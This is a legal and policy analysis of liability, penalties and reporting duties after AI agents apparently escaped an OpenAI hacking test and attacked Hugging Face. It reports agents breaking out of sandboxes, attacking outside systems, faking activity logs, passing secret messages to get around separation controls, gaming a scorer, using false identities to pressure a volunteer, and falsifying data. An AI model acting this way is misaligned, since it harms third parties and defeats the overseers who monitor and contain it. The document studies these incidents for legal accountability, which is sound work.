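Civil claims are generally easier to prove than criminal charges, because most don't require intent and the claimant only has to show that its version of events is more likely true than not. The difficulty is usually finding a claim that covers the loss.

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim over the July attack, but it has not publicly announced a lawsuit. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A court would probably award much less, because damages normally reflect what the victim lost. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, adds that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted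 organisations access to its models for defence. A victim that does business with the developer has good reasons to settle quietly, so the best claims may never reach a judge. A nonprofit and the state of California have sued over the attack instead.

### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove that the tester owed it a duty of reasonable care, that the tester failed to take that care, and that the failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

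Carelessness may be the easiest part of a case against OpenAI to prove. Klonick, a law professor, argues that the company behaved like an ordinary firm that cut corners, and quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Her argument has become stronger since she wrote in July, because OpenAI has disclosed that it received warnings in May and June. But her conclusion that someone "left the door open" is a little too simple, because the agents exploited previously unreported flaws in the package service.

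#### A worked example

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand proposed that omitting a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

In a hypothetical example, a developer plans a month of hacking tests in a sandbox that can reach the internet through one software service. A fully separate network would cost another $200,000. The developer estimates a 2% chance that agents will break into an outsider's systems, and an average harm of $5 million if they do. The expected harm is $100,000 (2% of $5 million), so the developer could reasonably decide that the separate network costs too much.

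In the second week, an alert shows that agents have taken control of the service, which raises the estimated chance of a break-in to 20% and the expected harm to $1 million. Even if the separate network would stop only 90% of escapes, it would prevent $900,000 of expected harm for $200,000. Continuing the test without the network is now careless, although the sandbox is no worse than it was a week earlier.

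Some precautions are so cheap that they are clearly worth taking. For example, checking every internet connection might cost $2,000 per test, which would be justified if it prevented one $5 million break-in in every 2,500 tests. Anthropic would find it hard to defend skipping such a check.

The formula is inexact because nobody knows the true probability that a new model will escape. Each side would hire an expert to estimate it, and American judges usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the formula shows why a developer should reconsider a test after every warning, and why it has to count strangers' losses as well as its own.

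#### Harm that the law may not compensate

Many negligence claims would be weakest on the type of loss, because American courts generally don't award damages in negligence for purely financial harm, meaning lost money without injury to a person or property. English courts have a similar rule. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover in negligence for the losses they suffered when a gas leak drove thousands of people, including their customers, from their homes near Los Angeles.

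A hacked company has a stronger negligence claim if agents corrupt its files or disable its servers, because it can call that damage to property. If they only read a database, its losses may consist of staff time and a consultant's bill. The company could also sue for interference with its property, but in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) the California Supreme Court rejected such a claim over a former employee's mass emails, because they had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their operation. Negligence law applies to an escaped test but may not cover the victim's main losses, which is probably the best support for Klonick's complaint that the July attack exposed a third party to harm with "no clear liability".

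### What California's AB 316 changes

In California, a developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent decided to attack. AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it could cover an independent tester as well as a developer. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the rule that such a defendant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

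Under the law, the claimant still has to prove every element of the claim, and the defendant can still offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and who else was at fault. OpenAI could not argue that the agents, rather than the company, were responsible for the attack, but it could argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected them to find several unknown flaws in the package service. Both arguments would use the same evidence of how inventive the agents were, so a judge might have to explain to the jury which conclusion it may draw from that evidence.

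AB 316 probably changes less than its wording suggests. The autonomy defence was weak anyway, since an agent isn't a person whose free choice could relieve its developer of blame. Claimants benefit mainly because they no longer need to spend time and money defeating it.

### Civil claims under the hacking laws

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets the victim of a violation sue for compensation and a court order. Such a claim avoids the rule on purely financial harm, because loss under the Act includes the victim's reasonable costs of investigation and repair and revenue lost while a service was down.

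The claimant must also show one of five circumstances listed in the Act, which include physical injury and a threat to public safety. Most claimants rely on losses of at least $5,000 within a year. A company can easily meet that threshold, since 40 hours of a consultant's time at $150 an hour costs $6,000. But a claimant may not be able to count the commercial value of a secret that an agent copied, because the Supreme Court observed in *Van Buren* that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harm.

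The threshold could also discourage testers from telling victims about intrusions. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they had presumably spent nothing responding to them before Anthropic got in touch. A tester that warns a victim may therefore prompt the spending that lets the victim sue.

The claimant's main obstacle is proving a violation of the CFAA, including intentional access. The lower standard of proof in civil cases helps the claimant if the dispute is over whether a manager understood a warning, but it doesn't change what "intentionally" means. Alston & Bird suggest that civil courts could look at what the companies that develop and supervise an agent knew, not only at whether a person directed each access. They based this partly on the injunction against Perplexity, which the Ninth Circuit set aside a few days later.

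Section 1030(g) also excludes claims for negligent design or manufacture of hardware or software. A victim therefore can't use it to sue the supplier of a flawed sandbox component. A developer might argue that the exclusion covers claims about a badly trained model too, because training a model is a form of software design.

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's own hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission or caused others to, took data and introduced a "computer contaminant". LASST wants a court order to prevent another attack, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely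 without merit".

LASST uses AB 316 to answer the objection that the agents did the hacking. But AB 316 doesn't show that OpenAI acted knowingly, which looks like the hardest part of the claim to prove. LASST may also have trouble showing that it has a right to sue, because the state hacking law gives that right to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

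Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that courts should add advanced AI to the list. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at breaking into systems and that guardrails will always be imperfect, so some risk remains even if everyone takes care. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciding what careful AI research looks like.

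To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts typically consider how likely and serious the harm is, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether the location suits it, and whether its value outweighs its danger. The claimant must show that the activity is abnormally dangerous but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

The July incidents are poor evidence for strict liability, because ordinary care probably would have prevented many of them. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago because ordinary care can prevent such leaks. A claimant who proves that a simple precaution would have contained an agent therefore strengthens a negligence claim but weakens a strict liability claim.

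Porcaro also accepts that the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm, while hacking mostly causes financial loss and data theft. He thinks courts might extend it, especially where a cyberattack causes physical damage, or that state legislatures could. English claimants would find the doctrine even harder to use. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords made a mill owner pay when water escaped from his reservoir into a neighbour's mine, but later judges confined the rule to damage to land and property on it.

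#### Whether it would deter useful tests

The usual objection is that testers who must pay for every accident will test less. Less testing could sometimes be desirable, because under a negligence rule a careful tester can run a dangerous experiment of little value without paying for the harm it causes others. But developers might also drop valuable tests.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test carries $1 million of expected harm to outsiders but would reveal a flaw that would otherwise cause $10 million of harm after release. The test is worth running. If strict liability covered only tests, and later victims could rarely prove negligence, the developer would save money by skipping the test. If strict liability also covered the released model, the developer would save $1 million by skipping the test but pay $10 million for the later harm. Porcaro's proposal would cover harm from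 both testing and using a model, which avoids the worst of this problem.

His proposal would still be hard on independent testers. A university researcher would bear the $1 million risk, while the developer would get most of the benefit of avoiding the later harm. A legislature could reduce this problem by holding developers strictly liable and keeping independent testers under negligence rules, provided the testers block outside addresses and monitor their runs.

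Strict liability might also make developers less willing to tell victims about intrusions the victims haven't noticed, since admitting that the developer's agent was responsible would prove most of the victim's case. This objection seems stronger than the one about testing, and a strict rule would probably need to include a legal duty to notify victims.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance. No court has yet made findings on its allegations.

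The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own policies, and misled the public by claiming to test models in secure environments with constant oversight. It also alleges other attacks, including some on foreign government databases containing health information, and accuses OpenAI of withholding details from the state's investigation.

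The state says the widely reported figure of more than 80 losses of control in testing comes from OpenAI's own admission to the Attorney General's office. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that the state's press release gives the figure as "at least 80". The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, which might cover both an agent that opened a forbidden folder on OpenAI's own network and one that attacked a hospital.

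*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against the practices it complains of, the return of money people lost because of them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained that the state had singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified.

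That last argument would carry little weight in a negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. The argument may work better as a reason for the judge to leave industry-wide standards to lawmakers.

The case is at an early stage. No ruling on the state's claims appears to have become public by early December 2026.

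#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a highway. California has to show that the interference is substantial, that it affects a considerable number of people and that OpenAI's conduct caused it. The usual remedy is abatement, which means making the defendant remove the danger or pay for its removal.

California courts have interpreted public nuisance broadly. In 2017, an appeals court upheld liability against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes despite knowing its dangers. The companies later settled for $305 million. Other states have been more cautious. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment over opioids in 2021, partly because it did not regard the harm as a violation of a public right.

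Hacking a private company looks more like a wrong to that company than to the public. California argues that unsafe tests threaten every computer connected to the internet. The state will probably also need to show that the danger continues, so OpenAI's repairs since July could be important to its defence.

#### Unfair competition

The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state can claim that a practice is unlawful because it breaks another law, such as the state hacking law, but it must then prove that violation. Deception may be easier to prove, because the state needs to show only that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to mislead the public, and it can compare those statements with what the company has since disclosed about its tests.

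Even if the state wins, Hugging Face may receive nothing for its clean-up. Penalties go to public funds, and the California Supreme Court held in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that private claimants under this law can recover only money or property in which they have an ownership interest, not ordinary damages. A customer who bought a subscription because of a false safety claim fits that rule much better than a company whose servers OpenAI's agents broke into.

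#### Why the count matters

The state is claiming $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as one violation. OpenAI could argue that it committed at most one because it made one decision to run the test. The state could argue for a much larger number.

| What a court might count | Number | Highest penalty for one defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents | 80 | $200,000 |
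| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Actions by an OpenAI agent that Hugging Face recorded | 17,600 | $44 million |
| Users who read a misleading safety claim (invented figure) | 100,000 | $250 million |

These amounts would double if the court imposed them on both defendants. Judges can also set a lower penalty after considering how serious the conduct was and what the defendant can afford. Rates differ by state. Florida's lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT users seeks up to $10,000 per violation and also includes claims for negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

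California courts have no fixed method of counting violations, but in deception cases they have looked at how many misleading communications a company made or how many people saw them. In 2022, an appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI's greatest financial risk may therefore come from what it told the public about its tests rather than from how many times its agents escaped. If the court counts only incidents, an order restricting how OpenAI runs tests would probably affect the company much more than the penalties.

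### Dividing the bill

When a test escapes its environment, several organisations have usually contributed. In California, a jury can assign a percentage of the blame to each party, including the victim. Each defendant is liable for all of the victim's recoverable financial loss and can then seek contributions from the other defendants.

Suppose a break-in costs a company $2 million, and a jury assigns 70% of the blame to the developer, 15% to a test contractor, 5% to the supplier of the sandbox software and 10% to the company itself, which had left a password exposed. The company can recover $1.8 million and may collect all of it from the developer. The developer can seek $300,000 from the contractor and $100,000 from the supplier, but if the contractor is bankrupt, the developer may have to absorb most of the contractor's share.

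The developer will often pay the largest share of the damages because it chooses the model, the safeguards and when to stop the test. This is especially clear in the Hugging Face case. According to Hugging Face's account, as quoted by Schneier, OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own infrastructure, and ExploitGym's maintainers did not help operate it. The maintainers are unlikely to be liable for a leak in OpenAI's sandbox just because they wrote a dangerous exercise.

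The supplier of OpenAI's package service could be sued because the agents escaped through flaws in the service. But it could reply that it sold a tool for distributing software, not a barrier to contain hundreds of hacking agents. Its licence probably limits what OpenAI can claim, but Hugging Face never agreed to it. The supplier would be in a weaker position if it had known about a flaw and delayed fixing it.

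A test contractor such as Irregular may carry more of the blame, since it chose the fictional company's name and, by Anthropic's account, shared in the misunderstanding about the internet connection. Its contract with Anthropic may include an indemnity, a promise by one to cover the other's losses, but a victim could still sue both. A contract for agent testing should therefore specify who checks the network and who pays if the check fails.

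The parties are likely to argue most about the victim's share of the fault. A developer could point to credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed and flaws in the site's own systems. Leaving a password exposed is careless, but a jury may be reluctant to reduce the damages much when the defendant's agents went looking for it. Other people were careless too. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the agents took over an exposed system at an infrastructure provider and launched the attack from it. Whoever left that system exposed was also a victim of the agents, but Hugging Face might blame them for making the attack easier.

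AISI is part of the British government, which people can sue for negligence in English courts, but an American victim would have trouble suing it in the United States. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had infected a man's computer in Maryland with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad.

### The SAFE AI Act and other proposals

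On December 2, 2026, three members of Congress released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. One clause would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A victim suing under this clause would avoid the main weakness of a claim under section 1030(g), which is having to prove that someone intended the intrusion.

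Hashim and colleagues call the liability scheme ambitious, but they don't report whether a victim would still have to prove carelessness. If victims didn't have to, the scheme would be a form of strict liability, and the arguments about deterring useful tests would apply. The clause would also do little for a hacked company unless it covered purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating the hack.

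Placing liability on developers would simplify cases like OpenAI's, where one company built the models and ran the test. It fits AISI's tests less well, because AISI chose the network access and filters for agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Under a broad reading of the clause, the two developers might have to pay for damage caused by those choices. This would give them a reason to demand control over outside tests, or to refuse to give outsiders a version without safeguards. Letting developers recover what they paid from a careless tester would weaken that incentive.

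The draft has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and is not yet law. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so they would not have applied until June 2028 even if Congress had passed it the day it was released. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), so California could presumably keep AB 316. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that an earlier Senate draft would have given AI companies a duty of care but overridden state AI laws. Under that draft, victims could have gained a federal duty to rely on but lost AB 316. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is another attempt to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat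 rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some claims over harm from AI easier to prove. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the recent incidents, including rules for harm during testing. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026, but it compensates only individuals, and a model still in testing may not have reached the market. If an agent hacks a European company during a test, the company will therefore still depend mostly on its own country's negligence law.

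## Duties to test and to report what a test finds

Most people who test agents have no statutory duty to do so, and no special duty to tell a regulator what they find. The AI safety statutes mainly bind the few companies that train the largest models. A firm that buys access to one of those models and builds an invoice agent on it can test the agent badly or not at all without breaking these statutes, although it could still lose a negligence case if it carelessly left out a test.

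### Who has to test

#### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act contains the clearest duty to red-team. It applies to companies that put a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" on the European market. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

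Article 55 doesn't specify how thorough the testing must be. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to consider four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its tests must bring out the model's full abilities and account for the possibility that the model hides them. Outside evaluators must normally take part. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

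A developer that follows the Code conscientiously will want to test a model with tools and without its refusals, roughly as OpenAI did in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. European law therefore encourages one of the riskiest kinds of test, so developers need to put as much effort into containing the model as into measuring it.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerns the timetable for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, and doesn't change the testing duty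 in Article 55. The Act doesn't apply to purely military systems.

Article 55 covers the model but not everything a customer attaches to it. For example, if the finance department gives the invoice agent an administrator's password, the model's developer has no duty to discover this.

#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most of its duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. About every three months, it must also send the state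 a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risks of using its models internally.

"Any assessment" is a weak requirement because SB 53 doesn't specify which tests the assessment must include. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 requires no audits, allows 15 days for a report and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

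The promises bind the developer once it has published them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that the company rejected the accusation. Such a dispute depends on what the developer's framework promised. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer may advise a developer not to name the tests it will run.

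New York and Illinois have adopted the same basic model with some additions. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which the law firm Wiley describes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act creates an office inside the state's financial regulator, which can write detailed rules and enforce the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Victims can't sue under the Act, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes.

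Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies mandatory independent audits as one of the law's main additions. The audits start in 2028, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. An auditor could catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised, but might find little to report if the developer had promised few tests.

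| | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Adversarial testing | Required | As the developer's framework promises | As the developer's framework promises | As the framework promises, with an independent audit |
| Time allowed for an incident report | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |

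#### Proposals in Congress

No federal law requires developers to red-team their models. Hashim and colleagues describe three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

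Approval before release would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Government evaluators inside the company might have helped more if someone had told them in June that agents were scanning the company's network.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define the term identically, and they ask whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify. Only California's law was in force at the time.

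Three of the definition's four clauses require actual harm. They cover death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury caused by a loss of control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" that materializes. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nothing publicly known about the Hugging Face attack comes close to meeting any of these three clauses.

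The remaining clause covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The exception for evaluations makes sense because testers often try to make a model deceive them, and without the exception a developer might have to report its own successful tests.

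#### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena, writing that month, thought the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

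OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, as METR concluded, and that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. This argument is reasonable for the scorer but weaker for the logs, which developers use to see what agents have done. The agents also used the message board to get around OpenAI's attempt to keep them apart. This part of the definition now looks easier to satisfy than it did in July, although a secret message is not necessarily deceptive.

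The deception also has to be aimed at the developer. In AISI's July exercises, an agent created false identities to pressure a volunteer to approve malicious code. The clause would not cover this deception because its target was an outsider.

#### Was the test designed to elicit this behaviour?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree because, as far as they know, nobody designed ExploitGym's hacking tasks to draw out an attack on a real company.

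Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to escape its controls, and a hacking test isn't designed to produce that. If legislators had wanted to exclude everything that happens during an evaluation, they could have left out the words about how the evaluation is designed.

Some tests would be harder to classify. Cameron recalls in *The five-day gap* that Anthropic told an early version of its Mythos Preview model to try to escape from a sandbox. The model escaped, then found a way onto the open internet, emailed the researcher and posted on public channels without being asked to. The exception would cover any deception involved in the escape, since Anthropic had requested the escape, but it's less clear whether it would cover deception in the steps Anthropic hadn't requested.

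#### Did the attack show a greater risk of catastrophe?

Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy. Nobody was physically hurt, the financial harm was limited, and copying test data is far removed from causing 50 deaths.

The incident arguably did reveal a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The definition lists kinds of conduct that could lead to a catastrophic loss, and OpenAI's agents engaged in two of them when they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. A cyberattack can also cause more than $1 billion in damage. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion. Cameron adds that OpenAI itself concluded from the incident that capabilities previously measured in tests do apply in the real world.

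OpenAI's best argument against a duty to report is probably that the attack demonstrated a serious risk of intrusion but not a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A court could agree, because OpenAI's agents were pursuing a narrow goal and sometimes asked Hugging Face's cloud systems to simulate destructive commands instead of carrying them out.

#### What officials have said

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has sided with OpenAI. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told legislators on August 10 that the incident did not meet the threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

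He didn't explain how he had applied the clause on deception. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had been asking about the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, so his answer may have concerned only those. He also spoke before OpenAI published its technical report later that month. The office afterwards told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the law doesn't cover this one. OpenAI's representative at the hearing, John Lindsay, declined to classify the incident while the company was still investigating.

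Snow's answer carries some weight because it is the view of the agency that runs the system, but no court appears to have reviewed it. OpenAI could cite it as evidence that not filing a report was reasonable.

### When a report would be due and what it would contain

Suppose the attack had been reportable under all of these rules. The deadlines would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident.

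| Deadline | Counting from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | Counting from June 27, when staff found agents using the message board |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | August 4 | July 12 |
| EU Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | July 25 | July 2 |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | July 23 | June 30 |

OpenAI told the public on July 21, before any of the deadlines in the middle column. A reporting duty would therefore have made the most difference if it had covered the June warning. Under a 72-hour rule, a regulator would have heard about that warning more than a week before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen during the attack.

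Reporting deadlines also depend on when the period begins. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes an agreed text for New York that would give developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred. Under such a rule, a developer can gain time by delaying that determination.

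An incident report in California needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena would also ask how strong the sandbox was, what the prompts encouraged, whether the developer had seen earlier incidents, and how long it took to detect the breach and warn the people affected. A truthful two-sentence report could leave out everything OpenAI later disclosed about May and June.

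The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state can pass them to legislators and the federal government, and from January 2027 it must publish anonymised totals each year. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where members of the public can also file reports. An independent tester or a hacked company could therefore report an incident that the developer believes it does not have to report.

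### The European duty to report serious incidents

The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends mostly on harm. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code is more useful for cases like the Hugging Face attack because it sets a deadline specifically for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. A company that signed the Code has five days to report such a breach and must then send fuller reports until the matter is resolved.

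OpenAI could argue that the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. This argument is stronger for its research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold and which accounted for roughly 5% of the agents' activity. The case for a European report may therefore depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller share of the attack. The Commission could reply that a company must manage a model's risks throughout its development, including before release, but that is harder to argue for a model the company never intended to sell.

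### When the victim doesn't know who attacked it

A hacked company may have its own reporting duties, which usually begin before anyone identifies the attacker. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. California generally gives companies 30 days to tell residents that someone has taken certain kinds of their unencrypted personal information, such as passwords for online accounts.

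Cameron thinks this puts victims in a difficult position, because who was responsible for an attack can affect how a company should describe it and sometimes whether the company has to report it. Hugging Face was in this position when it published its account on July 16.

Suppose an invoice agent escapes from a test and copies 2,000 customer records from a supplier. The supplier sees a stranger using a stolen password and has to assume that the stranger may sell the data, so it may warn all 2,000 people to watch for fraud. If the tester phones the next morning, explains what happened and shows that it has isolated the records, the supplier may be able to tell the regulator that the risk is low. European law lets a company report in stages, so the supplier should file what it knows on time and correct it later.

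SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victim when its agent hacks someone. The developer reports to the state, or to the police or another public authority in an emergency. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. A duty to warn the victim directly would be narrower and probably more useful, since the victim could change its passwords the same day.

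### Flaws that a test uncovers

An agent may find a security flaw in someone else's product even if it never leaves the sandbox. American law generally doesn't require the finder to tell the manufacturer. Researchers instead follow a custom called coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately, give the manufacturer time, often 90 days, to fix it, and then publish. OpenAI took at least the first of these steps when it told the supplier of its package service about the flaws its agents had exploited.

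Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The duty applies when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. An escaped test agent doesn't clearly fit that description, because nobody meant any harm. A manufacturer would still be wise to report such a case, because criminals may have found the same flaw.

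People may also disagree about whether the agent found a flaw. OpenAI described its agents as using previously unknown flaws against Hugging Face. Cameron notes that Hugging Face's own account didn't use that term, and that one of the routes may have been a known feature that lets datasets run code. The distinction affects what needs to be fixed. It also affects the result of the test, because an agent that misuses a known feature has shown less skill than one that discovers a new flaw.

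The number of flaws is also becoming a problem. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that about 50 organisations had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month of Project Glasswing, a defensive programme using the company's models. She said fixing them quickly enough had become harder than finding them. At the same hearing, Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks said the company had scanned 130 of its products with AI and found 26 vulnerabilities. It stopped producing software until it had fixed them. A volunteer who maintains free software in the evenings can't do that, so testers who send hundreds of automated reports should rank them by severity and include fixes where possible.

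The scope document should state who reports a flaw and when. Otherwise, a contractor that finds a dangerous flaw in a supplier's product may discover that its confidentiality agreement forbids telling the supplier.

### How a reporting duty can weaken testing

A developer that has to report what its tests find can avoid reports by testing less. Arnold and Llerena make this point about laws that attach duties to a risk assessment without setting a minimum standard for it. Such a law gives a company a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it.

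Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a team that ran the test 3,000 times would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one case, compared with about 40% for a team that ran it 300 times. If one case is enough to require a report, a developer can cut its chance of having to file by more than half, without hiding any results, by running the test 300 times instead of 3,000.

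A report to a regulator may later help a claimant in a lawsuit, so lawyers may advise testers to write down as little as possible.

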